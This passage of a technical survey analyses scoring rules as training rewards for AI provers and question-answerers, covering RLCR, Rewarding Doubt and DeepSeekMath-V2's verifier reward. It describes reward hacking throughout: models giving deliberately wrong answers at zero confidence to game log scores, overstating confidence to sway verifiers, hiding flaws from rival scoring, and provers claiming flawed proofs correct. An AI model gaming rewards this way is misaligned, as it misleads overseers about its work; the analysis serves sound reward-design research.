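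For a verdict of correct or incorrect, the requirement follows from the payments $f(c)$ for a correct proof and $g(c)$ for an incorrect one, where $c$ is the expert's stated confidence that the proof is correct. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes Shi and colleagues' experts as reporting first and acting afterwards. An expert who has stated $c$ has no reason to sabotage the proof as long as $f(c) \ge g(c)$. Under the Brier score, $f(c) - g(c) = 2c - 1$, so an expert who has stated a confidence below one half is paid more if the proof is incorrect.

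A prover acts first and reports afterwards, so we need to check whether $G$ ever falls as $p$ rises. The slope of $G$ at $c$ is $f(c) - g(c)$, so $G$ never falls if $f(c) \ge g(c)$ for every $c$, which is the same condition as when the report comes before the action.

One way to meet this condition is to add 1 to the Brier score when the proof is correct. The difference becomes $2c$, which is never negative, and the expected reward for an honest report becomes $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. The expected reward is now 0.49 for the sincere attempt and still 0 for the worthless proof.

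Shi and colleagues also found that, with $n$ forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism may in the worst case cost the principal on the order of $n$ times as much as one without this protection. That hardly matters for a single model, whose reward is a number and not money. A more important problem is that the developer must be able to reward the outcome she prefers, which is a valid proof, but she can only reward a verdict on the proof.

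A forecaster may also lose something by doing good work. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who decide each week how hard to work on a joint project while betting on its success. Within a certain range of losses and rewards, they work hard and report truthfully if hard work brings a net reward outside the market. If it brings a net loss, they slack off but still report truthfully. If it brings neither, they may slack off and misreport as well. For a prover, the proof term is the outside reward, and a penalty on long outputs would be an outside loss.

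### A forecaster who cares how the forecast is used

Boutilier studied an expert who can't change the event but has a stake in the decision that follows the forecast. For example, a mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating the chance of rain.

The remedy is a compensation rule. The principal sets the expert's net reward to a proper scoring rule, subtracts whatever the expert already gains from the decision, and pays her the remainder.

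A prover has such a stake if it is rewarded when a user accepts its proof. Suppose the user relies on proofs with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, the prover receives a bonus of 0.05 when she does, and the rest of its reward is the Brier score. With $p = 0.7$, stating 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.01 but adds the 0.05 bonus. Exaggerating to 0.8 raises the expected reward for every $p$ between about 0.58 and 0.8. Deducting 0.05 from the score whenever the prover states at least 0.8 removes the incentive.

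Boutilier assumes that the principal knows the expert's stake, but he also derives bounds on misreporting when she knows it only roughly. In the example, if the deduction were 0.01 too small, the expert could gain only by exaggerating by at most 0.1, since a larger exaggeration would lose more than 0.01 under the Brier score. He also suggests making the curve of net scores bend more sharply near the points where the decision changes, so that misreporting is penalized most where it would do the most harm.

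A developer knows the stakes she wrote into the reward, so this assumption is easier to meet for a model than for a weather forecaster. But she must not compensate for the proof term, even though the model gains it apart from its forecast. Deducting it would leave only the Brier score.

### Shares in the proof

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, an expert recommends an action, forecasts its outcome, and is paid once the outcome is known. They give an example in which a version of the Brier score, where a perfect forecast earns 1, rewards a bad recommendation. The best action makes all $m$ possible outcomes equally likely, so an honest forecast earns $1/m$. The expert instead recommends a bad action that leads to a bad outcome with certainty, because forecasting that outcome earns 1.

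They prove that if a scoring rule never rewards a bad recommendation, it can strictly reward accuracy only about the recommended action's expected utility. If it also rewarded accuracy about the rest of the outcome distribution, a forecaster could sometimes score better by recommending a worse action whose outcome is easier to predict.

Their solution is to sell the expert shares in the principal's project. Let one share in a proof pay the verdict $s$, and offer shares at every price from 0 to 1. A model that buys all the shares priced below $c$ makes a profit of

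$$\int_0^c (s - x)\,dx = c\,s - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$$

If $\mu$ is the mean of the model's forecast for the verdict, its expected profit is largest at $c = \mu$, where it equals $\mu^2/2$. We can therefore read $\mu$ from the model's purchases, and a proof with a higher $\mu$ always has a higher expected profit. When the verdict $s$ is 0 or 1, twice the profit is $s - (s-c)^2$, which is the Brier score, $-(s-c)^2$, plus 1 if the proof is correct.

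If the verdict can be 0.5 as well as 0 or 1, the two rewards can favor different drafts. Suppose the model has a safe draft that will certainly get 0.5 and a bold draft that will get 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The bold draft has the higher mean verdict, 0.6. Under $s - (s-c)^2$, the safe draft has an expected reward of 0.5 and the bold one 0.36, because the bold draft's expected squared error is 0.24 even with the best report. With shares, the expected rewards are 0.125 for the safe draft and 0.18 for the bold one. So a developer who wants the highest mean verdict should sell shares or, equivalently, use the reward $s^2 - (s-c)^2$.

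For a yes-or-no verdict, the mean is $p$, so the theorem doesn't limit what the developer can elicit. With three grades, she can still elicit the mean, but she can't also give the model a strict incentive to report its probability of each grade honestly without sometimes rewarding a worse proof.

### When the forecast itself moves the verdict

So far the model has influenced the verdict only through the proof. A verifier that reads the self-analysis before grading might also be swayed by a confident tone. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analyses forecasts with this kind of effect. In his drift model, a stated confidence $c$ changes the true probability from $p$ to

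$$\varphi(c) = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)p$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the drift, not the weight of the proof term. The expected reward is $\varphi(c) f(c) + (1-\varphi(c)) g(c)$. Its slope at $c = p$ is $\alpha\,(f(p) - g(p))$, because the other terms cancel when the rule is proper. For the symmetric rules that Chan considers, this slope is zero only at $p = 0.5$. For any other uncertain event, the forecaster gains by moving the report away from $p$.

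Under the Brier score with $p = 0.7$ and a drift of 0.2, the best report is about 0.77. That report raises the true probability only to about 0.71, so it is still an exaggeration. Adding 1 to the score for a correct proof solved the spoiling problem but makes this one worse. The best report rises to about 0.93, because the model now also gets more reward when it persuades the verifier. A developer who rewards good verdicts should therefore hide the self-score and the self-analysis from the verifier that grades the proof.

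Chan also looks at audits, with an expected fine that grows with the distance between $c$ and $p$. The fine is almost flat near the truth, so under a strictly proper rule no finite fine makes reporting the exact truth optimal, although larger fines bring the best report closer to it. Combining the audit with a constant payment does make the truth optimal, because the forecaster can then affect only the fine.

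Chan doubts that this carries over to algorithmic systems, since it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on them. A developer could deduct the fine from the training reward. Setting the fine is harder because it depends on $p$, and Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true probability. A constant payment would also give the model no reason to write a good proof.

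### Correct forecasts that can't exist

Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences what it predicts. Building on 2023 work by Oesterheld and co-authors, Boeken and colleagues define such a forecast as correct if it equals the probability that results from making it. There may be no correct forecast if, for example, a verifier searches a flawed proof hard and finds the gap when the stated confidence is above 0.5, but skims the proof and passes it otherwise. High confidence then leads to a verdict of 0 and low confidence to a verdict of 1. If the verifier instead trusted the model, there would be more than one correct forecast, because confidences of 0 and 1 would both come true.

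Conditional forecasts avoid this problem. In the example, the model would state one probability for a hard search and another for a skim. Boeken and colleagues show that, when we know only which variables can influence which, correct forecasts are guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. A prover meets this requirement if the verifier reads only the proof, because the verdict on a given proof then doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

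Even so, an ordinary scoring rule can reward false forecasts. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) with two actions, one that succeeds with probability 0.5 and one with probability 0.25. The principal takes the action with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets the first action chosen and scores −0.25 under the Brier score. If she claims that the first action has only a 0.2 chance, the principal takes the second and she scores about −0.19 on average. Her false forecast is never tested because the principal doesn't take the first action. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on how forecasts affect the choice of action, every ordinary scoring rule that responds to the forecast fails in this way in some cases.

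*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the incentive to steer the decision by making several forecasters compete for a fixed total. In a simple version, each of two forecasters earns her own score minus her rival's. If both know the same facts, an easy question raises both scores equally, so neither gains. But a prover may know about a gap that its rival has overlooked. If the prover states 0, the rival states 0.9 and the verifier finds the gap, the prover wins by 0.81. This kind of competition could therefore reward a prover for writing proofs with well-hidden flaws.

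### Removing the penalty for uncertainty

Of the two parts of the Brier score's expected penalty, $(c-p)^2$ and $p(1-p)$, only the second invites spoiling. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the first part alone. If $n$ independent verdicts are available, and a fraction $\hat p$ of them are favourable, the penalty

$$(\hat p - c)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

averages out to $(c-p)^2$ for any $n$ of at least 2. Honest reports on a sincere attempt and on a worthless proof then have the same expected score, 0, and a proof term of any positive size is enough to favour the sincere attempt.

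The difficulty for a prover is getting independent verdicts. Running the verifier ten times on one proof averages over the verifier's own randomness, but any uncertainty the model has about whether a step is valid stays the same from run to run. If all ten verdicts agree, $\hat p$ is 0 or 1, the correction is zero, and only the Brier penalty remains.

### Outcome first, small score second

The other solution in the October 2025 paper leaves the penalty for uncertainty in place and outweighs it. The forecaster states what would follow from each action, and the principal takes the action with the highest forecast utility. The forecaster receives the utility that results, plus a small strictly proper score for the forecast about the action taken:

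$$\text{reward} = U + \Delta \cdot S'$$

Both $U$ and $S'$ lie between 0 and 1. Boeken and colleagues assume that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than $\Delta$.

In the proof, let $u^*$ be the expected utility of the best action. A forecaster who brings about the best action expects to earn at least $u^*$, since the score can't be negative. With any other action, she expects a utility below $u^* - \Delta$ and a score payment of at most $\Delta$, for a total below $u^*$. So she always prefers the best action. Given that action, the utility doesn't depend on her report, and because the score is strictly proper, her only optimal report is the truth about that action.

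For a prover, the actions are the proofs it could submit and the utility is the verdict. If $S'$ is 1 minus the squared error and $\Delta$ is 0.5, the sincere attempt with $p = 0.7$ earns 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 1.095, and the worthless proof earns 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Under $S'$ alone, the worthless proof would earn more, 1 compared with 0.79. Claiming certainty about the sincere attempt earns 1.05, which is less than the 1.095 from reporting 0.7 honestly.

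The prover picks its proof directly instead of issuing forecasts for a principal to act on, but the argument still applies because it only involves comparing expected rewards. The developer can easily get a suitable bounded score by adding 1 to the Brier score or by truncating and rescaling the log score. Hiding the self-score from the verifier keeps the forecast from affecting the verdict.

Boeken and colleagues suggest assuming a gap between actions when the choice is between two courses, such as whether to perform a risky operation. This is the assumption that fails for proofs, because a model can change any line of its proof and so can always find two submissions whose expected verdicts are almost equal.

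The safe and bold drafts have mean verdicts of 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose the model states a probability for each of the three grades and $S'$ is the three-grade Brier score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With a weight of 0.5 on $S'$, the safe draft earns 1.00 and the bold one 0.98, so the model submits the worse draft. The theorem guarantees that it submits the bold one if the weight is below 0.1, the difference between the means. If the bold draft's chance of success were closer to 0.5, that difference would shrink and the weight would have to be smaller. No fixed positive weight leads the model to submit the better draft from every pair, in line with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem.

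The damage is limited, however, because the score can add at most $\Delta$. The model therefore never gives up more than $\Delta$ in expected verdict to be more predictable, whether or not the gap exists. Honesty about the submitted proof does not depend on the gap either. A developer could almost eliminate spoiling by making the weight tiny, but this would also weaken the incentive for honesty. At a weight of 0.05, a model that claims certainty when $p = 0.7$ loses only 0.0045, which may be too little to have much effect when training on noisy rewards. She can use a larger weight for a yes-or-no verdict, because the mean verdict is the success probability and the curve of the scoring rule determines how large the weight can be.

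## 2025: Brier and log scores as rewards for language models

When a question has a known answer, the usual training reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer, and "I don't know" gets 0, so a model does best by always guessing. The reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so it gives the model no incentive to state confidence that matches its accuracy.

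Models trained with a correctness-only reward tend to become overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, rose during training. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though training made it more accurate. Damani and colleagues asked another such model who had won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. It named the wrong person and gave its confidence as 100 out of 100.

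Researchers usually measure such errors with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A model that is right 63 percent of the time and always states a confidence of 0.63 has a calibration error of zero, but a user can't use its confidence to decide which answers to trust. Most studies therefore also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means stated confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

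### A log score for trivia answers

In March 2025, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues in Munich proposed the log score as a training reward in *Rewarding Doubt*. The model answers a question and then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing this number by ten gives $c$, and the reward is $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

A model that states 10 and is wrong would score minus infinity, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip the confidence to lie between 0.001 and 0.999, so that the worst payment is $\ln 0.001$, or about −6.9, and then rescale all rewards to lie between −1 and 1. (Their printed formula for wrong answers puts the limit at the wrong end and would leave $\ln 0$ in place, but their text describes clipping at both ends.)

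Clipping makes the rule not quite strictly proper, because all confidences below 0.001 earn the same reward, as do all those above 0.999. This hardly matters on an eleven-step scale, where clipping changes only the rewards for 0 and 10. The clipped score still discourages claims of certainty, because stating 10 has a higher expected reward than stating 9 only if the model's success probability is above about 0.978. Under the Brier score, the threshold is 0.95.

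Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevent spoiling by generating the answer first and then treating it as a fixed part of the input. The reward applies only to the text that states the confidence, so the model can't raise its reward by answering badly.

The main experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Before training, the model stated a confidence of 8 or more for most answers. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent. The closest competitor was a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. The probe had a slightly lower calibration error, 0.019, but a lower AUROC, 0.82.

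The trained model's calibration error also fell on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, the error barely changed, rising from 0.282 to 0.293, although the AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64. The gains on TriviaQA also varied between models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the error fell from 0.36 to 0.13.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also trains only the model's stated confidence, not its answer, but it uses the Brier score without reinforcement learning. Before a model writes its confidence, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner computes the Brier penalty for each number and averages the penalties, weighted by these probabilities. Training therefore adjusts the probability of every number at once, whereas reinforcement learning scores only the number the model writes. The expected average is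 lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its chance of being right. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, the calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

Both methods calibrate a model's confidence without training it to answer better. A model still learning to write proofs needs a reward that improves both its proofs and its calibration.

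### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

In July 2025, Damani and colleagues introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (c-a)^2$$

A right answer earns 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.36 at 0.2. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.2. The formula adds 1 to the Brier score when the answer is correct, and the same addition removes the incentive for sabotage in Shi and colleagues' prediction markets.

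Their Theorem 1 states that, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. It also states that, when each answer is reported with its honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts follow from subtracting the expected Brier penalty, derived earlier, from the probability $p$ that the answer is right:

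$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero at $c = p$ and lowers the reward everywhere else, so reporting $c = p$ maximizes the reward. An honest report earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$ between 0 and 1, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and state its true probability.

Suppose a model is considering two answers, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4 of being correct. If it reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is 0.49 for the first answer and 0.16 for the second. If it gives the second answer and claims certainty, its expected reward is 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20.

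The formula weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the success probability from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.0925. A correctness-only reward would add 0.05 in both cases.

### Why the log score can fail here

Damani and colleagues warn that the Brier term can't be replaced by just any proper scoring rule. With the log score in its place, an honest report earns

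$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This expected reward is 0 at $p = 0$, falls to −0.31 at about $p = 0.27$, and returns to 0 at about $p = 0.65$. A model with a 50 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberate mistake reported with zero confidence. Increasing the reward for correctness shrinks the range of $p$ in which a deliberate mistake scores better, but never eliminates it, because the slope of the log part goes to minus infinity as $p$ approaches 0. With any bounded proper score, including a clipped log score, a large enough reward for correctness does eliminate that range.

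To test this, Damani and colleagues built a guessing game. The model sees up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and must predict the next draw. The prompt also allows it to answer −1, which is never right, with a confidence of 0. Trained with the log version, the model answered −1 almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. Trained with the Brier version, it made real predictions, with an accuracy of 34.4 percent and a calibration error of 0.02.

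On real questions from HotpotQA, unlike in the guessing game, the model trained with the log score did not learn to deliberately give bad answers. Its accuracy was 59.5 percent and its calibration error 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier score. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already tries sometimes, and the guessing game's prompt suggested the bad answer.

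The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because spoiling also occurred on HotpotQA when Damani and colleagues removed the correctness term. They started with a model that already answered 63 percent of the questions correctly and trained its whole output on the Brier score alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score was perfect. In that run, spoiling raised the expected reward on every question where the model had any doubt. With the log score and a correctness term, it did so only where $p$ was below about 0.65.

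### The training runs

In RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1, in that order. A proof followed by a self-analysis and a self-score has the same layout. Damani and colleagues trained two models from Qwen2.5-7B, one on HotpotQA and the other on Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems.

For HotpotQA they used 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one of the two from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For mathematics they used 15,000 problems of suitable difficulty. A program compared each answer with a reference answer.

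The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model wrote 32 responses to each question, and the algorithm made responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The table compares the original model, a model trained on correctness alone, and the RLCR model. It also includes a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers are right.

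| Training data and method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: original model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
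| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness only, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone. On mathematics, the errors were 0.10 and 0.26. Any loss of accuracy on HotpotQA was too small to detect, since the two models differed by 0.9 percentage points and the margin of error with 1,000 test questions was about three.

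On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness scored as it would have if it had claimed certainty on every question. It was wrong 37 percent of the time, so its calibration error would be 0.37, and its AUROC would be 0.50 because every answer would have the same confidence. The original model's calibration error was higher only because it was wrong more often. Correctness-only training improved the model's answers but left its confidence near 1.

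Damani and colleagues also tested how much the written analysis contributes to calibration. When they told the RLCR model to skip it, the calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to write an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

A simpler reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer left the calibration error at 0.31. It only trains the model to judge whether its chance of success is above one half.

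RLCR also worked with other models, though not always as well. With OLMo-2-7B, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.38 when the reward was for correctness alone. With the newer Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23, compared with 0.36.

### Unfamiliar questions and separate classifiers

The HotpotQA models were also tested on six other benchmarks, from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. Correctness-only training raised average calibration error on these tests from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR reduced it to 0.21. On the question about the Jerlov Award, the RLCR model's answer was also the wrong person, but with a confidence of 0.25.

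An average calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and results vary widely between benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the RLCR model was right only 12 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA it was less well calibrated than the correctness-only model, with an error of 0.30 against 0.09. Damani and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the correctness-only model states 85 to 100 percent confidence on everything and happened to be right on about 90 percent of these questions.

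On familiar math problems, the separate classifier had the same calibration error as RLCR and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR was better calibrated on unfamiliar subjects, but a second type of classifier, trained on the Brier score, came close with a calibration error of 0.27. A developer who only needs to rank attempts at familiar kinds of problems might prefer a classifier, though this would require training and running two large models.

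RLCR matched the classifier's AUROC of 0.78 after a short warm-up. Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500 analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, because the analyses RLCR produced on mathematics were too generic. The warm-up also lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8 percent, because the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. A one-line warning in the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8 percent.

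Later work has kept this reward but questioned how well models can learn from it. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same formula. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming tasks, models trained with RLCR use only a few confidence values and state the same ones for right and wrong answers. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues had instead found confidences spread over the whole range. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence values it produces during training. If it never states 0.3, it cannot learn from the reward that 0.3 would have been the best report. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy can also suffer, depending on the weight of the Brier term.

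### A training step that undoes the scoring rule

Standard GRPO divides each response's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Damani and colleagues left this step out. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with a log-score reward to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. In a simulation with known probabilities, the division drove every forecast to the highest value allowed when the true probability was above one half, and to the lowest when it was below.

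In these experiments, all the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so they share one outcome. Suppose they lie close together around $c$. Whether or not the event happens, the spread of their rewards is proportional to the slope of the reward for that outcome. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, the sizes of the slopes when the event happens and when it doesn't are in the ratio $1-c$ to $c$, and this ratio makes honesty optimal. Dividing the rewards by their spread makes the two slopes equal in size. A slightly higher forecast then gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't, so raising the forecast increases the expected reward whenever $p$ is above one half. This is how the linear rule behaves, and it explains the extreme forecasts.

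*AlphaBet* (2026) shows that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. RLCR's groups differ because they can contain both right and wrong answers, so the argument applies to them directly only when all the responses succeed or fail together, for example because they all give the same answer. More generally, a proof about the reward carries over to training only if the training algorithm preserves the expected reward's ordering of reports.

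### From reference answers to verdicts on proofs

In the training runs of both Damani and colleagues and Bani-Harouni and colleagues, a program marked each short answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. Damani and colleagues restricted their mathematics problems to those with numerical answers because they had found that errors in checking answers could make training unstable.

Theorem 1 allows any binary signal, so it still holds if $a$ is a yes-or-no verdict from a verifier that can miss a false step. Both incentives then apply to the verdict rather than to the validity of the proof. For a numerical answer, the verdict and correctness almost coincide, because no wording can make 71 match a reference answer of 63. But the wording of a proof can affect whether a verifier notices a gap.

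The second half of the theorem fails when a verdict can be 0.5. In the earlier two-draft example, the same formula favoured the safe draft even though its average verdict was lower.

RLCR also gives no reward for the content of the analysis. One of the mathematics problems asks how many different films five friends watched. The RLCR model correctly accounted for the films all five had seen together but did not subtract the repeats among films only some of them had shared, so it answered 71 instead of 63. Its analysis described the approach as reasonable and examined the problem's wording for uncertainty.

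## November 2025: DeepSeekMath-V2 pays a prover to agree with its verifier

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025, four months after RLCR appeared. The reward used to train the model depends on both what it writes about its proof and the grade it gives itself. A trained verifier replaces RLCR's reference answers, the model reports one of three grades instead of a confidence, and the agreement term uses the absolute error instead of the Brier penalty. The use of absolute error determines how much a self-score can reveal.

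### Training the verifier

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them. Its first drafts tended to be short and full of errors, so it revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then graded each proof in a random sample as 0, 0.5 or 1.

The verifier reads a problem, a proof and the grading instructions, describes any flaws it finds, and ends with a grade. In reinforcement learning, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the expert's. An exact match gave a reward of 1, a grade one step off gave 0.5, and a grade of 0 where the expert gave 1 resulted in no reward. A format check set the reward to 0 if the output lacked required phrases or a grade in the right place.

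One grading instruction deliberately separates the verdict from validity. A solution that relies on a published result can't get a 1 unless it also proves that result. For example, someone could prove the five-colour theorem in one line by citing the much harder theorem that four colours are enough for any drawing without crossing lines. The argument would be valid, but its verdict should be below 1. A model that grades its own work under these instructions has to predict how the verifier will apply them.

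### Why DeepSeek added a meta-verifier

Under this first reward, a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof a 0 earned the full reward even if the flaw it described did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and judges whether the flaws named in the analysis are real and justify the grade. To create its training data, mathematicians scored the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1.

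The meta-verifier's instructions tell it to give 0 if none of the named flaws holds up and 0.5 if only some do. If all of them hold up, or the analysis names none, the score is 1, unless the wording is inaccurate or the grade doesn't follow from the flaws listed, in which case it is 0.5. (It deducts nothing for flaws that the analysis leaves out.)

The meta-score then became a third factor in the verifier's reward, so a correct grade supported only by invented flaws received no reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned these scores, so the improvement partly reflects training on the same measure. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained with a similar reward, but its meta-verifier compares each analysis with an expert's assessment of the proof.

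As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find and grading by hand became slower. DeepSeek automated the grading by having the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a flaw. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade passed this check, the proof received that grade. If no reported flaw passed, it received a 1. DeepSeek sent the remaining proofs to experts or left them out of the training data.

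In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no rate of agreement. A grade of 1 means repeated attempts found no real flaw. If the verifier missed an error every time, the flawed proof would therefore enter the next round of training marked as correct.

### The prover's reward

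A prover rewarded only for the verdict on its proof has no incentive to assess itself accurately, because its self-score doesn't affect its reward. When Shao and colleagues asked their prover to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They don't report how often this happened. The prover could repair a flaw once the verifier had pointed it out, so its main weakness was in self-assessment.

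They then added an agreement term to the reward. The prover follows its proof with a self-analysis in the same format as the verifier's, and the meta-verifier gives this self-analysis a meta-score $m$. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,s + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|)\cdot m$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The table gives the total reward for each combination when $R_{\text{format}}$ and the meta-score are both 1.

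| Verdict | Self-score 0 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

A lower meta-score reduces only the agreement term. Suppose the verdict is 0.5 and the model predicts it correctly, but lists one real flaw and one imaginary one in its self-analysis. The meta-score is then 0.5, and the total falls from 0.62 to 0.50.

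According to Shao and colleagues, this reward favours faithfully admitting errors over falsely claiming correctness, is highest for correct proofs that the model scores as correct, and makes it a good strategy to find and fix as many flaws as possible before finishing. The table's values are consistent with all three claims. For a proof with a verdict of 0, the reward is 0.24 if the model admits failure and 0 if it claims success. Repairing a minor error and updating the self-score to match raises the reward from 0.62 to 1.00, and all of that increase comes from the proof term.

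But each row of the table assumes a particular verdict, which the model doesn't have when it writes its self-score. Even a model that can assess its proof accurately can't predict the verdict with certainty, because the verifier may find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next.

### What the prompt asks for

The prover's prompt includes the same grading criteria that the verifier uses. It tells the model to look for problems in its own solution, fix as many as it can, and give itself a 1 only if it can't find any. If the model can't fix them all, the prompt says it is "totally ok to faithfully present the issues". It describes the worst response as a wrong solution presented as correct, whether the model is lying or just hasn't checked carefully. It then warns, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

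The reward formula has no separate penalty for cheating. A model that claims a 1 for a proof with a verdict of 0 loses the 0.24 it could have earned from the agreement term, whether or not it made the claim in good faith. If the verifier misses the flaw, the model loses nothing. Although the prompt instructs the model to be honest about whether its proof is valid, the formula rewards it for matching the verifier's verdict.

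### The best self-score for a finished proof

The published formula determines which self-score has the highest expected reward, although Shao and colleagues don't derive it. Take a finished proof and set the meta-score to 1. Let $p_0$, $p_{0.5}$ and $p_1$ be the model's probabilities for the three verdicts. A self-score of 1 earns an agreement reward of 1 if the verdict is 1, half of that if the verdict is 0.5, and nothing if it is 0. Working out the other two in the same way gives these expected agreement rewards:

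| Self-score | Expected agreement reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | $p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}p_{0.5}$ |
| 0.5 | $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}p_{0.5}$ |
| 1 | $p_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}p_{0.5}$ |

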